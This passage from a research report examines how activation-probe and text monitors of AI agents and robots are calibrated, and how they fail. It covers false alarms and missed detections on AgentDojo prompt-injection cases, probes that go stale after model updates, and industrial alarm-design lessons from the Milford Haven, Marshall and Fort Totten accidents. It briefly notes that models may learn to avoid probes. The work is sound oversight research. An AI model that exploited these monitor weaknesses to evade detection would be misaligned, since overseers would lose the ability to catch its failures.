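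| Benchmark and monitor | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms | 5% limit: detected | 10% limit: false alarms | 10% limit: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.94 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| Models Under Pressure, text and activations | 0.96 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR, text | 0.90 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| LASR, text and activations | 0.93 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
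| AgentDojo, text | 0.79 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 0.80 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, text and activations | 0.80 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, mean activations | 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.87 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Activations helped most on Models Under Pressure. At the 5% limit, adding them raised detection by 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 43. The gain at the 10% limit was 8 points and could be due to chance. On LASR, the gains were 11 points at the 5% limit and 4 points at the 10% limit. About a fifth of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but when Gao left them out, the gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points.

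On AgentDojo, the probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 dangerous cases at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit. These figures are not quite comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts cases of ten attempts each. Still, anyone who chose a probe by AUROC would have picked this one.

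Gao had named the last-token probe as the main one in advance. At the 10% limit, this probe detected 20 of the 38 dangerous cases but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases that had a harmless attempt. At the same limit, the text monitor caught the same cases with or without activations added.

The rates also varied by kind of work. At the 5% limit, every correct alarm came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. The text monitor's false alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall, so an operator who supervised only Slack agents would have seen false alarms much more often than the overall rate suggests.

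### Too little data, overlapping scores and a changed mix of tasks

On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had harmless calibration runs for only 23 kinds of request. That was too few for the procedure to set a threshold, even for the 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. A report could have presented this as a 0% false alarm rate. Harmless runs may be scarce because web agents often fail. The three agents that Levy and colleagues tested completed 24% of tasks on average, and 15% without breaking a rule. More harmless runs would let a team set a threshold, but nobody knows yet how much the probe would then detect.

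LASR had plenty of calibration data, and the combined monitor stayed within both limits. It missed 28% of refusals at the 5% limit because the scores of refused and answered requests overlapped. A less cautious threshold, set without the 95% guarantee, raised the activation probe's detection rate only from 72% to 75%. More calibration data would therefore improve detection little at this limit, and the team would need a better probe or an additional signal.

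Training a probe specifically for low false alarm rates might help. When Gao did this in an exploratory test on LASR, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The probe with the higher AUROC is therefore not always the better alarm. The test is not enough evidence to recommend the training method, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

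AgentDojo had 100 harmless cases for calibration, enough to set both thresholds. But the calibration and test cases came from different user tasks, and the scores on harmless cases evidently differed too. The last-token probe gave 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If both sets had come from the same mix, the chance of 14 or more would have been less than 1 in 500. Robot detectors had the same problem when their false alarm rate, which was meant to stay within 20%, reached 31% on new tasks. A larger calibration set drawn from the wrong tasks would only make the team more confident in a bad threshold. The calibration tasks have to resemble the agent's actual work, and someone has to keep checking the false alarm rate afterwards.

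A limit on false alarms across whole runs may still be workable. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on records of agents' actions and the results, without using activations. With false alarms nominally limited to 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught an average of 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. These were ordinary task failures, so the figures don't measure how well it would catch an agent that obeys an attacker. Two simpler methods caught more than 80% of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alerts came just before the run ended, when an operator could do little.

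### Whether an alarm would have helped

The AgentDojo test included only 38 dangerous cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. Gao therefore labelled the evidence insufficient, and did not add cases afterwards. Detecting none of 38 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, which would still be poor.

The ten-attempt rule matters more. With a single attempt per case, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 dangerous cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 under the main rule. When Gao repeated the analysis for each of the ten attempts separately, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0 to 96%. These results vary too much to predict how a probe would perform on another agent. Both agent tests also used only one layer of a single small model, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack.

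Gao did not measure how long people would need to review the alarms, what would be lost by blocking harmless work, or whether stopping an agent would improve the outcome. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested the last of these with a small language model that read agents' steps and predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the text the agent was reading.

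An agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 had answered 64% of a set of research questions correctly. With these interventions, it answered between 35% and 39%. The warnings had thrown it off tasks that it would otherwise have completed. Vasudev and colleagues express the effect as

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

where p is the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. In a trial on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interventions could help only if more than 82% of tasks were going to fail anyway. The actual figure was 89%, and in the full test the best version raised the success rate from 6% to 9%.

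In these experiments the warning went to the agent. A human operator could look at a false alarm and let the agent continue, which would probably lower d but would take up the operator's time. The formula still applies, and a team could estimate all three quantities in a small trial before switching an alarm on. Vasudev and colleagues suggest using 50 tasks for the trial.

### When the model changes under the probe

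A threshold that works today may fail after the next update, because the updated model computes different activations while the probe stays the same. Engineers call such a probe stale. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two language models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes again. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered it that much in only 1 to 3% of tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that standard probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after small rounds of fine-tuning on one model.

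The new model usually still contains the information in a different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and calculated how to convert the new activations into the old format. In a smaller set of tests, this conversion restored at least half of the lost AUROC, or brought AUROC back above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

AUROC can also stay the same while the alarm fails. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the cases, and therefore AUROC, doesn't change, but more harmless cases cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their 1% thresholds fixed across 16 updates of public models. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by less than 0.006.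 In another test, the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. Operators might never notice that drop, although they would soon notice the extra false alarms.

Routine updates may be less disruptive than these figures suggest. Nine of the ten large increases came in tests that started from a base model, and most of those tests compared it with its chat version. Turning a base model into a chat model changes it more than an ordinary release does. All the models were fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

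Correcting the false alarm rate after a model update takes little work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold using the new scores, which brought the false alarm rate back to within about 2% of its target. This needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must not include harmful ones. When they added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold rose so far that the probe detected fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. Converting the activations, as Duan did, often left the false alarm rate off target, so a team that does this should still check the threshold. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, and checking that rate requires labelled dangerous cases.

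Models or users may also learn to avoid a probe, which would lower its detection rate without any change in the false alarms.

Agents need a further check after an update. A team can run old transcripts through the new model to get new scores, but the updated agent may take different steps and reach situations that the transcripts don't contain. To certify a 5% limit again, the team would need to have the new version carry out at least 59 independent harmless tasks.

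## Refinery alarms: the Milford Haven explosion and the standards on alarm design

A designer can't work out from a limit on false alarms per task, such as Gao's 5%, how many alarms one person can deal with in an hour or what that person should do about each one. Engineers in the oil, chemical and power industries have worked on both problems since the 1990s, and their standards now contain definitions, target figures and a procedure for reviewing alarms. None of this work tested probes. A refinery alarm usually comes from an instrument that measures something definite, such as the level of liquid in a tank, but a probe score has no such plain meaning.

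### Five hours at Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept one running, a fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. About five hours later there was an explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives this sequence:

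1. A valve at the outlet of a process vessel was shut, although the control system indicated that it was open.
2. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel until it was full.
3. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas away for burning.
4. More liquid arrived than the flare system could handle, and an outlet pipe broke at the drum that separates liquid from the gas.
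5. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, met a source of ignition some 110 metres away and exploded.

Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and nobody died. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so firefighters cooled nearby vessels and let the fires burn until Tuesday evening.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators in the control room received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Their screens showed many separate readings but no overview of the process, and the reading for the crucial valve was wrong. To find the fault while alarms kept arriving, they would have had to notice that far more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

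HSE concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also attributes the accident to other failures. The company had maintained its instruments poorly and modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Given these failures, fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion.

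The investigators recommended training for long, stressful upsets and screens that show the state of the whole process, including how much material enters and leaves. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes their three recommendations about alarms. Operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and should get no more alarms than they can effectively monitor. The ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on a person's response to an alarm from the control system.

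### The rule that an alarm needs a response

A survey for HSE found that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry. Bransby and Jenkinson presented its early conclusions in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997). The survey became the main basis of a guide, known to engineers as EEMUA 191, that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published in 1999. The current, fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), adds material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

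The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued its own standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and ISA has begun work on a third edition. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted ISA-18.2 for international use as IEC 62682. The second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), separates mandatory requirements from recommendations, so an auditor can check whether a plant conforms.

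All three documents define an alarm as a signal that requires a response from the operator. A message that a pump has started as planned is therefore not an alarm, even if it is useful. EEMUA has separate categories for such messages, including alerts, events and prompts, which can go in a log or on a less prominent part of the screen. When a signal sounds like an alarm but needs no action, it distracts operators, and they learn to put off responding to alarms.

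The rule leaves some room for argument about what counts as a response. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that alarms should point to conditions "requiring timely assessment or action", so going to look at something may count. The document also requires each alarm to have a defined response and to give the operator enough time to carry it out.

Even experienced operators disagree about which alarms need action. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) describes an exercise in which 13 operators on a simulator refresher course sorted the same 28 alarms into five categories, from "action" to "nuisance". All 13 chose "action" for one alarm, but for another, two chose "action", three "check", three "noted" and five "little use". Their overall agreement was 0.175, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Operators in a second exercise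 scored 0.196. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for conclusions with serious consequences. A designer therefore can't settle whether an alarm is useful by asking one experienced operator.

### Rationalisation

Plants decide which alarms to keep through a formal review called rationalisation. For each alarm, a team that normally includes operators and process engineers records a possible cause, the consequence if nobody responds, the correct response and the time available. The team removes any alarm it can't justify, and sets a threshold and priority for each of the others.

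Take a tank that overflows when the liquid reaches 480 cm. The team might record:

- **Cause:** the pump that empties the tank has stopped, while liquid still flows in.
- **Consequence:** flammable liquid spills over the top.
- **Response:** close the inlet valve from the control room, and if it doesn't move, send someone to close it by hand.
- **Time needed:** 15 minutes, to allow for the walk to the valve.

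If the level can rise by 2 cm a minute, the threshold follows from these entries:

threshold ≤ 480 − 2 × 15 = 450 cm

A higher threshold would give fewer alarms, but some would leave too little time for the response. If normal work often takes the level above 450 cm, the team has to change something else, for instance by fitting a valve that closes faster.

An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon it follows. An alarm for an overflow in 15 minutes would outrank one for a slow loss of product quality, and one for an overflow that left only five minutes to act would rank higher still.

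The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean reducing the number of alarms by an order of magnitude, and that companies struggle to do this without weakening operators' awareness of the plant. An alarm that needs no action may still give an experienced operator information. Stanton et al.'s *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* argues that efforts to reduce alarms have been less successful than engineers expected, apparently because they deprive operators of information. A partial solution is to keep the information on the screen and remove only the sound and the need to acknowledge the alarm.

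### How many alarms one operator can handle

The standards' best-known target is an average of about six alarms an hour for each operator in normal work, with about twelve an hour as the manageable maximum. Six an hour leaves ten minutes to notice each alarm, find the cause, act and check the result. But an operator who gets 48 alarms in ten minutes and none for the rest of an eight-hour shift also averages six an hour, so the average can meet the target even when a burst is unmanageable.

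The standards therefore have a separate measure for bursts. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Under the definition used by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The IEC and EEMUA targets are both fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after something goes wrong (IChemE, 2021). At Milford Haven, even if the two operators had divided the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes.

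The usual target is for about 80% of alarms to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At six alarms an hour, an operator would get about 38 low-priority, seven medium-priority and two or three high-priority alarms in an eight-hour shift. If most alarms were high priority, the label would not help operators decide what to do first. IEC presents its split as an example, so a plant with good reasons can use a different one.

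These figures rest mainly on the HSE survey, industrial experience and agreement among engineers. They did not come from experiments that measured how well operators perform at different alarm rates. Atkinson ran the simulator at two to four alarms per ten minutes, or 12 to 24 an hour, because the survey and EEMUA gave that as the industry average. An ordinary plant was therefore at or above the limit of what the standards call manageable. The targets are sensible goals for improvement, but nobody has shown that operators' performance drops sharply at 12 alarms an hour.

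The experiment by Stanton et al. supports the general concern about speed. Alarms arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and people had to pick out the relevant ones, which made up 2, 6 or 10% of the total. How many they detected depended on the rate of alarms but not on the share that were relevant. Even the slowest rate was 450 alarms an hour, so the result applies to floods like the one at Milford Haven, where alarms came every 2.4 seconds, but hardly at all to a target of six an hour. The test was also too short to show how people respond after months of false alarms, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue.

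Many workplaces miss the targets by a wide margin. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, compared records from 11 ships with the IEC and EEMUA figures. About 48,000 hours of data contained some 40 million alarm-related events, or more than 800 an hour, though some of these events may not have been new alarms. The ships had too many alarms when something went wrong and an overwhelming number of nuisance alarms. A few faulty alarms often cause much of the trouble. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a case in which nine alarms produced 85% of the activity. Repairing those nine would have helped more than redesigning the screens.

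### A score that flickers around its threshold

A common source of nuisance alarms is a reading that hovers near its threshold and triggers the same alarm again and again. Refinery instruments do this because of noise and ripples in a tank. A probe score may do it whenever the robot's situation is ambiguous. Suppose a probe gives one score a second, with an alarm above 0.60:

0.57, 0.61, 0.59, 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.57, 0.64, 0.66, 0.63, 0.59, 0.52, 0.48

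Without a filter, the operator gets four alarms in seven seconds, all about the same event. Engineers have three simple remedies. A deadband sets the level at which the alarm clears below the level that triggers it, so small dips don't end the alarm. An on-delay makes the alarm wait until the score has stayed high for a while. An off-delay keeps the alarm on until the score has stayed low for a while.

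| Filter | Number of alarms | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | second 2 |
| Deadband: clears only below 0.55 | 1 | second 2 |
| On-delay: needs three high scores in a row | 1 | second 10 |
| Off-delay: needs three low scores in a row to clear | 1 | second 2 |

All three stop the repetition, but the on-delay postpones the first alarm by eight seconds. That delay would not matter to a refinery operator who has 15 minutes to act. But a robot arm can fail within five seconds of starting, in which case the alarm would come after the failure.

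One advantage of the on-delay is that it can remove a false alarm altogether if the score is high for only a moment. A deadband or off-delay removes only the repeats, so the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm stays the same. A team that uses an on-delay should therefore calibrate the threshold with the delay in place. Otherwise the threshold will be stricter than necessary and the probe will miss more failures.

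When filters aren't enough, an operator can shelve an alarm, which means silencing it for a limited time. If a dirty camera on one robot keeps triggering its probe, the operator might shelve that alarm for an hour while a technician cleans the lens. People can forget that an alarm is shelved, so the IEC standard covers how to display and record shelved alarms and how to review them at a change of shift, with separate provisions for the most important alarms.

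In suppression by design, the control system automatically hides an alarm whenever the state of the plant makes it meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has switched off. A robot's control system could likewise hide "failure likely" while a technician moves the arm by hand. Similar logic can reduce alarm floods, in which one fault often triggers dozens of alarms. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineers' meeting describes how a rule of "one cause, one alarm" cut 696 alarms to 233. If the lights fail in a warehouse and 20 probes react at once, a single message about the lights would be more useful than 20 about robots. But suppression can hide a real danger if its logic is wrong, and EEMUA includes an example of a hazard study to carry out before switching suppression on.

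### How much protection an answered alarm provides

Safety engineers measure protection by how much it reduces the frequency of an accident. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without an alarm. If the alarm and the operator together prevent nine overflows out of ten, the tank will overflow once in a hundred years. The risk reduction factor is 10, and the probability of failure on demand (the chance that the protection fails when needed) is 0.1.

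Engineers commonly assume that a person answering an alarm reduces risk by no more than a factor of ten. HSE's guidance *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* classes an alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident by up to this much as a "low integrity" safety function. A company can claim a larger reduction, but it must then treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system and meet a stricter standard, BS EN 61511.

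The arrangement depends on the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator controls, such as a valve, and it fails if any of these fails. HSE's guidance does not specify how reliable a designer may assume the operator to be. Atkinson observes that safety studies often use 0.1 as the probability that the operator fails to respond correctly, without any real justification. The tenfold limit on risk reduction is therefore a convention, and the actual probability of failure for a tired operator in an alarm flood could be much higher.

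The same calculation applies to a probe. If the probe catches a share d of failures in time, and the operator responds correctly and in time to a share r of those alarms, then

risk reduction factor = 1 / (1 − d·r)

This assumes that a correct response always prevents the harm. The factor reaches ten only if d·r is at least 0.9. A level sensor that works 99% of the time, with an operator who responds correctly 90% of the time, gives a factor of 9.2. Using Learn-then-Test, Podolinsky and colleagues caught an average of 58% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 37% on new ones. With the same operator, probes with those detection rates would give factors of 2.1 and 1.5. A perfect operator would raise these only to 2.4 and 1.6, because operators can't respond to failures that the probe doesn't catch in time. For current probes on robot arms, missed failures limit the protection more than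 the usual allowance for human error does.

Plants that need more protection add automatic systems. HSE's *Control systems* distinguishes alarms from protection such as trips, interlocks and emergency shutdown. The tank might have an alarm at 450 cm and a separate switch that closes the inlet valve at 470 cm. If each cuts the risk tenfold and they fail independently, together they cut it a hundredfold. The switch therefore needs its own sensor, since a shared level gauge that sticks at 300 cm would disable both. A robot that sounds a tone at a score of 0.6 and stops automatically at 0.9 has the same problem, because both responses depend on one probe. A failure that the probe doesn't detect will trigger neither. A second layer of protection would need a different source, such as a force sensor in the arm's wrist.

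### Rationalising "failure likely"

The table compares the answers for the tank with those a rationalisation team would give for a probe alarm that displays only "failure likely".

| Question | "Tank level high" | "Failure likely" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the likely cause? | The outlet pump has stopped | Unknown: perhaps a poor grip, the wrong object or an unfamiliar scene |
| What happens if nobody responds? | Flammable liquid overflows | Anything from a missed mushroom to a broken glass |
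| What should the operator do? | Close the inlet valve | Look at the robot, then decide |
| How much time is there? | At least 15 minutes | Unknown: the failure may be minutes away or already over |
| How can the operator tell that the response worked? | The level falls | The score may fall, but with some probes it can only rise |

The team could fill some of these gaps without a better probe. The consequence depends largely on the task, and the control system has that information. An alarm from an arm that carries glass can therefore have a higher priority than an alarm from one that sorts sponges. A camera image next to the alarm would help the operator find the cause, since automatic failure labels are still unreliable on new tasks.

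HSE's wording allows for assessment as well as action, so "look at the robot" might count as a defined response, but it is a weak one because looking prevents nothing. The operator still needs a second response, such as a retry or a stop, and enough time to carry it out after looking. If the arm paused safely when the alarm went off, the operator would have that time.

If the robot or agent doesn't pause after a warning, the hardest thing to ensure is that the operator has enough time to respond. The team that set the tank alarm worked backwards from the overflow to the threshold, so every alarm leaves the operator 15 minutes if the assumptions about the flow hold. A conformal threshold doesn't account for response time, so a probe can meet its false alarm target exactly and still give every correct warning too late. To justify the probe's alarm, the team deploying it would have to check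 on recorded failures how many warnings came early enough for a person to act.

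## Alarms that controllers dismissed: the Marshall oil spill and the Washington Metro crash

An early warning doesn't help if the people who receive it decide it is false. This happened at a pipeline control centre in 2010 and, in a different way, on the Washington Metro in 2009. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both. Neither case involved a probe, but in both a computer inferred a danger that staff could not see, and staff were used to getting the same kind of alarm when there was no danger.

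### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Indiana across Michigan to Ontario. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. On Sunday 25 July 2010, staff were shutting the line down for a planned ten-hour pause when it split open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) gives this sequence, in Michigan time:

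| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures. The Marshall pumping station shuts down automatically, and three alarms appear almost at once. |
| By 6:03 p.m. | The operator also has a severe leak alarm. |
| 6:05 p.m. | An analyst blames a harmless gap in the oil. Within minutes the leak alarm clears. |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a very strong smell. Firefighters search but find no source. |
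| Monday, 4:04 a.m. | The next shift restarts the line. A leak alarm appears within eight minutes, but pumping continues for about an hour. |
| 7:20 a.m. | Staff restart the line again and pump for half an hour, with more leak alarms. |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager sees no need and agrees to a third start. |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker calls to report oil in a creek. Staff close the valves a minute later. |

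About 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of oil escaped. Staff had pumped 81% of it into the broken pipe during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and the clean-up had cost about $767 million by October 2011.

The leak alarm came from software called the Material Balance System. It used measurements of pressure, flow, temperature and density to calculate how much oil should be moving through each section of the line, then compared the result with the flow meter readings. A large enough difference triggered an alarm.

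The calculation works only for a pipe full of liquid. Where the pressure drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. Engineers call this column separation. It often happens on high ground or when a line starts or stops, and it makes the software unreliable. Operators usually close the gap by raising the pressure, for instance by pumping in more oil.

A rupture also leaves a gap, because oil runs out of the pipe, and the software then shows the same signs of column separation. Staff therefore couldn't tell from the display whether the pipe had ruptured or the gap was harmless, and the usual remedy for a harmless gap sent more oil into the leak.

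Other evidence pointed to a leak. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, so a large gap was unlikely. During the first restart, the pressure just downstream of the Marshall station never rose above 3 pounds per square inch, compared with 486 before the rupture. The operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour only 71,062 gallons had reached the terminal at the far end. Under Enbridge's procedures, staff had to treat a shortfall of more than 10% as a confirmed leak. The operator told a colleague that the line had either drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

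Staff had some reason to expect a harmless cause. In 2010, analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. One analyst estimated that three in five were due to column separation. Few of the staff had experienced a real rupture, and their training simulator didn't include the leak software's alarms. But Line 6B's record gave much less support for a harmless explanation than experience across the whole network did. The control centre had recorded only three column-separation alarms on the line in the previous year, none of them near Marshall.

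### Who could stop the line

The people who could interpret the alarm were not the people in charge of the pipeline.

| Role | Interpreting the leak alarm | Stopping or restarting the line |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Saw the alarm and a few of the software's displays | Could stop the line for any safety reason |
| Shift lead | Nearly always passed the alarm to the analyst | Advised the operator and consulted the supervisor |
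| Analyst | Judged whether the software was working correctly | Had no formal authority |
| On-call supervisor | Relied on the analyst | Could approve a restart |

Operators therefore had the authority to stop the pipeline without fear of punishment, but they lacked a way to challenge the analyst. An operator and a shift lead told investigators that they had no training in the leak software, and the supervisor didn't have the technical knowledge to question the analyst.

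The analysts and the control room also used different words for alarms. When the software showed a gap, analysts were instructed to report that it was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator. The control room expected a verdict of "valid" or "false". On Monday morning, a shift lead asked for one and the analyst answered "false". Calling an alarm unreliable leaves open whether there is a leak, but staff took "false" to mean there was none. They had relied on the analyst to decide whether the line was leaking, but after the accident the analyst said that judging this from the pressures had been the operator's job.

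Staff needed a manager's approval to restart the line after an alarm judged valid, but not after one judged false. Once an alarm had been judged false, anyone who wanted to keep the line closed had to argue against the expert.

Enbridge had a rule meant to prevent this. In 1991 one of its pipelines ruptured in Minnesota and spilled 1.7 million gallons, while staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then told operators to shut a line down if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. Such a rule is weak when operators can always find a plausible explanation. A separate procedure required a shutdown if staff could not close a suspected gap within ten minutes, but on Monday a shift lead used an unapproved draft that allowed extra time to refill the pipe. One operator told investigators that staff had become used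 to exceeding the limit.

A rough calculation shows how far the burden of proof was from where it should have been. Enbridge put its lost revenue from the accident at $13.2 million. The line was closed for about 63 days, so a day's delay cost around $210,000. If clean-up costs rose in proportion to the oil spilled, the restarts added about $620 million. Waiting a day for someone to inspect the line was then worthwhile if the chance of a leak was higher than

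210,000 / 620,000,000 ≈ 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,000.

Staff could not have known how much the spill would cost, and the estimate excludes losses to Enbridge's customers. Stopping the pipeline for a full day after every leak alarm would also have been far too expensive. But the pipeline had almost no pressure and most of the oil was missing, so the chance of a leak on Monday morning was surely much higher than 1 in 3,000.

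The regional manager also doubted that the pipe had ruptured because somebody would have smelled the oil and called. By then residents had been calling 911 for almost 13 hours. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control centre had asked people near Marshall whether they had noticed anything. Staff had heard nothing from residents and took this as evidence that the pipe was intact, although nobody had told local people clearly enough whom to call.

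### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the crash to a fault in the equipment that detects trains.

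The Metro's main lines are divided into about 3,000 electrical sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, the control system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied when the signal doesn't arrive. A broken wire also blocks the signal, but this kind of fault is safe because it only makes trains stop unnecessarily.

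The transmitter in the circuit near Fort Totten produced stray electrical pulses, which leaked through the equipment rack into the receiver and looked like the normal signal for an empty track. The system therefore registered the track as empty while a train was standing on it.

Five days before the crash, a crew had replaced a part of this circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. In tests after the crash, the stray pulses kept the circuit from detecting a train at 55% but not at 30% or 60%. From the day of the repair, the circuit failed to detect almost every train. At first this did no harm. The system sends speed commands only to trains it detects, so each undetected train received none, slowed down and coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again.

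On 22 June, train 214 was already moving slowly behind another train and stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The train behind it was running automatically. The system had ordered that train to stop, but 39 seconds later authorised it to travel at 55 miles an hour. The crash followed within 48 seconds. Investigators found the driver's emergency brake button pressed down.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

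Monitoring software in the control centre compared the readings of neighbouring track circuits and raised an alarm when they were inconsistent. Each week, about 5,000 alarms were for sections that read as occupied when there seemed to be no train, and about 3,000 were for sections that read as empty when a train should have been there. The alarms averaged about 48 an hour, or 16 at each of the three control consoles, which is above the manageable rate in the refinery standards. About 100 circuits caused most of them, many by "bobbing", or flickering between occupied and empty.

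The Metro classed both kinds of alarm as minor because bobbing circuits set off both in bursts. If no controller acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. This made sense for reports of trains that weren't there, which mostly cause delays, but a section that wrongly reads as empty can cause a collision.

The software also removed a train from the controllers' map, without an alarm, if every sign of it vanished for 30 seconds. This rule deleted more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week, but it would also remove a real train that the track circuits had stopped detecting.

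Even a prominent alarm would probably have come too late for the controllers. They had less than a minute and could not change the automatic speed commands, so they would have had to reach the driver by radio. The maintenance staff, though, had five days' notice from the same faulty readings.

The repair crew had noticed the circuit bobbing and reported it before going off duty. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. It never appeared on the list of incidents that managers reviewed because it wasn't linked to an incident. Over the next five days, staff completed 39 preventive and nine corrective work orders, mostly for problems that kept controllers from setting routes for trains. "The mentality now is move trains," the crew's supervisor told investigators.

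A second team inspected the circuit on the day of the repair without knowing about the work order. They laid a wire across the rails near the transmitter to imitate an axle, and the circuit detected it. After the crash, investigators found that the circuit still detected a wire near the transmitter, the only place where it worked reliably, but missed one in the middle.

The Metro also had a clear warning four years earlier. In 2005 another circuit failed to detect two stopped trains in a tunnel, and the drivers behind them braked to a halt about 50 feet and 20 feet short of a collision. Engineers then wrote a program to search stored data for impossible movements. A four-car train can't completely leave one section within three seconds of entering the next, so if a section reads as empty sooner than that, its circuit has probably stopped detecting a train. This is a much more specific sign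 of danger than the minor alarms, though some circuits that the program flagged later turned out to be sound. The engineers also introduced a more thorough test for repaired circuits. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew about this test, which would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten.

### What changed afterwards

The NTSB recommended that Enbridge train its control centre staff as teams twice a year, including on the leak software, and make leak detection accurate during starts, stops and column separation. It asked the US pipeline regulator to require team training across the industry and to extend its skills checks, which then applied only to operators, to everyone involved in operating decisions.

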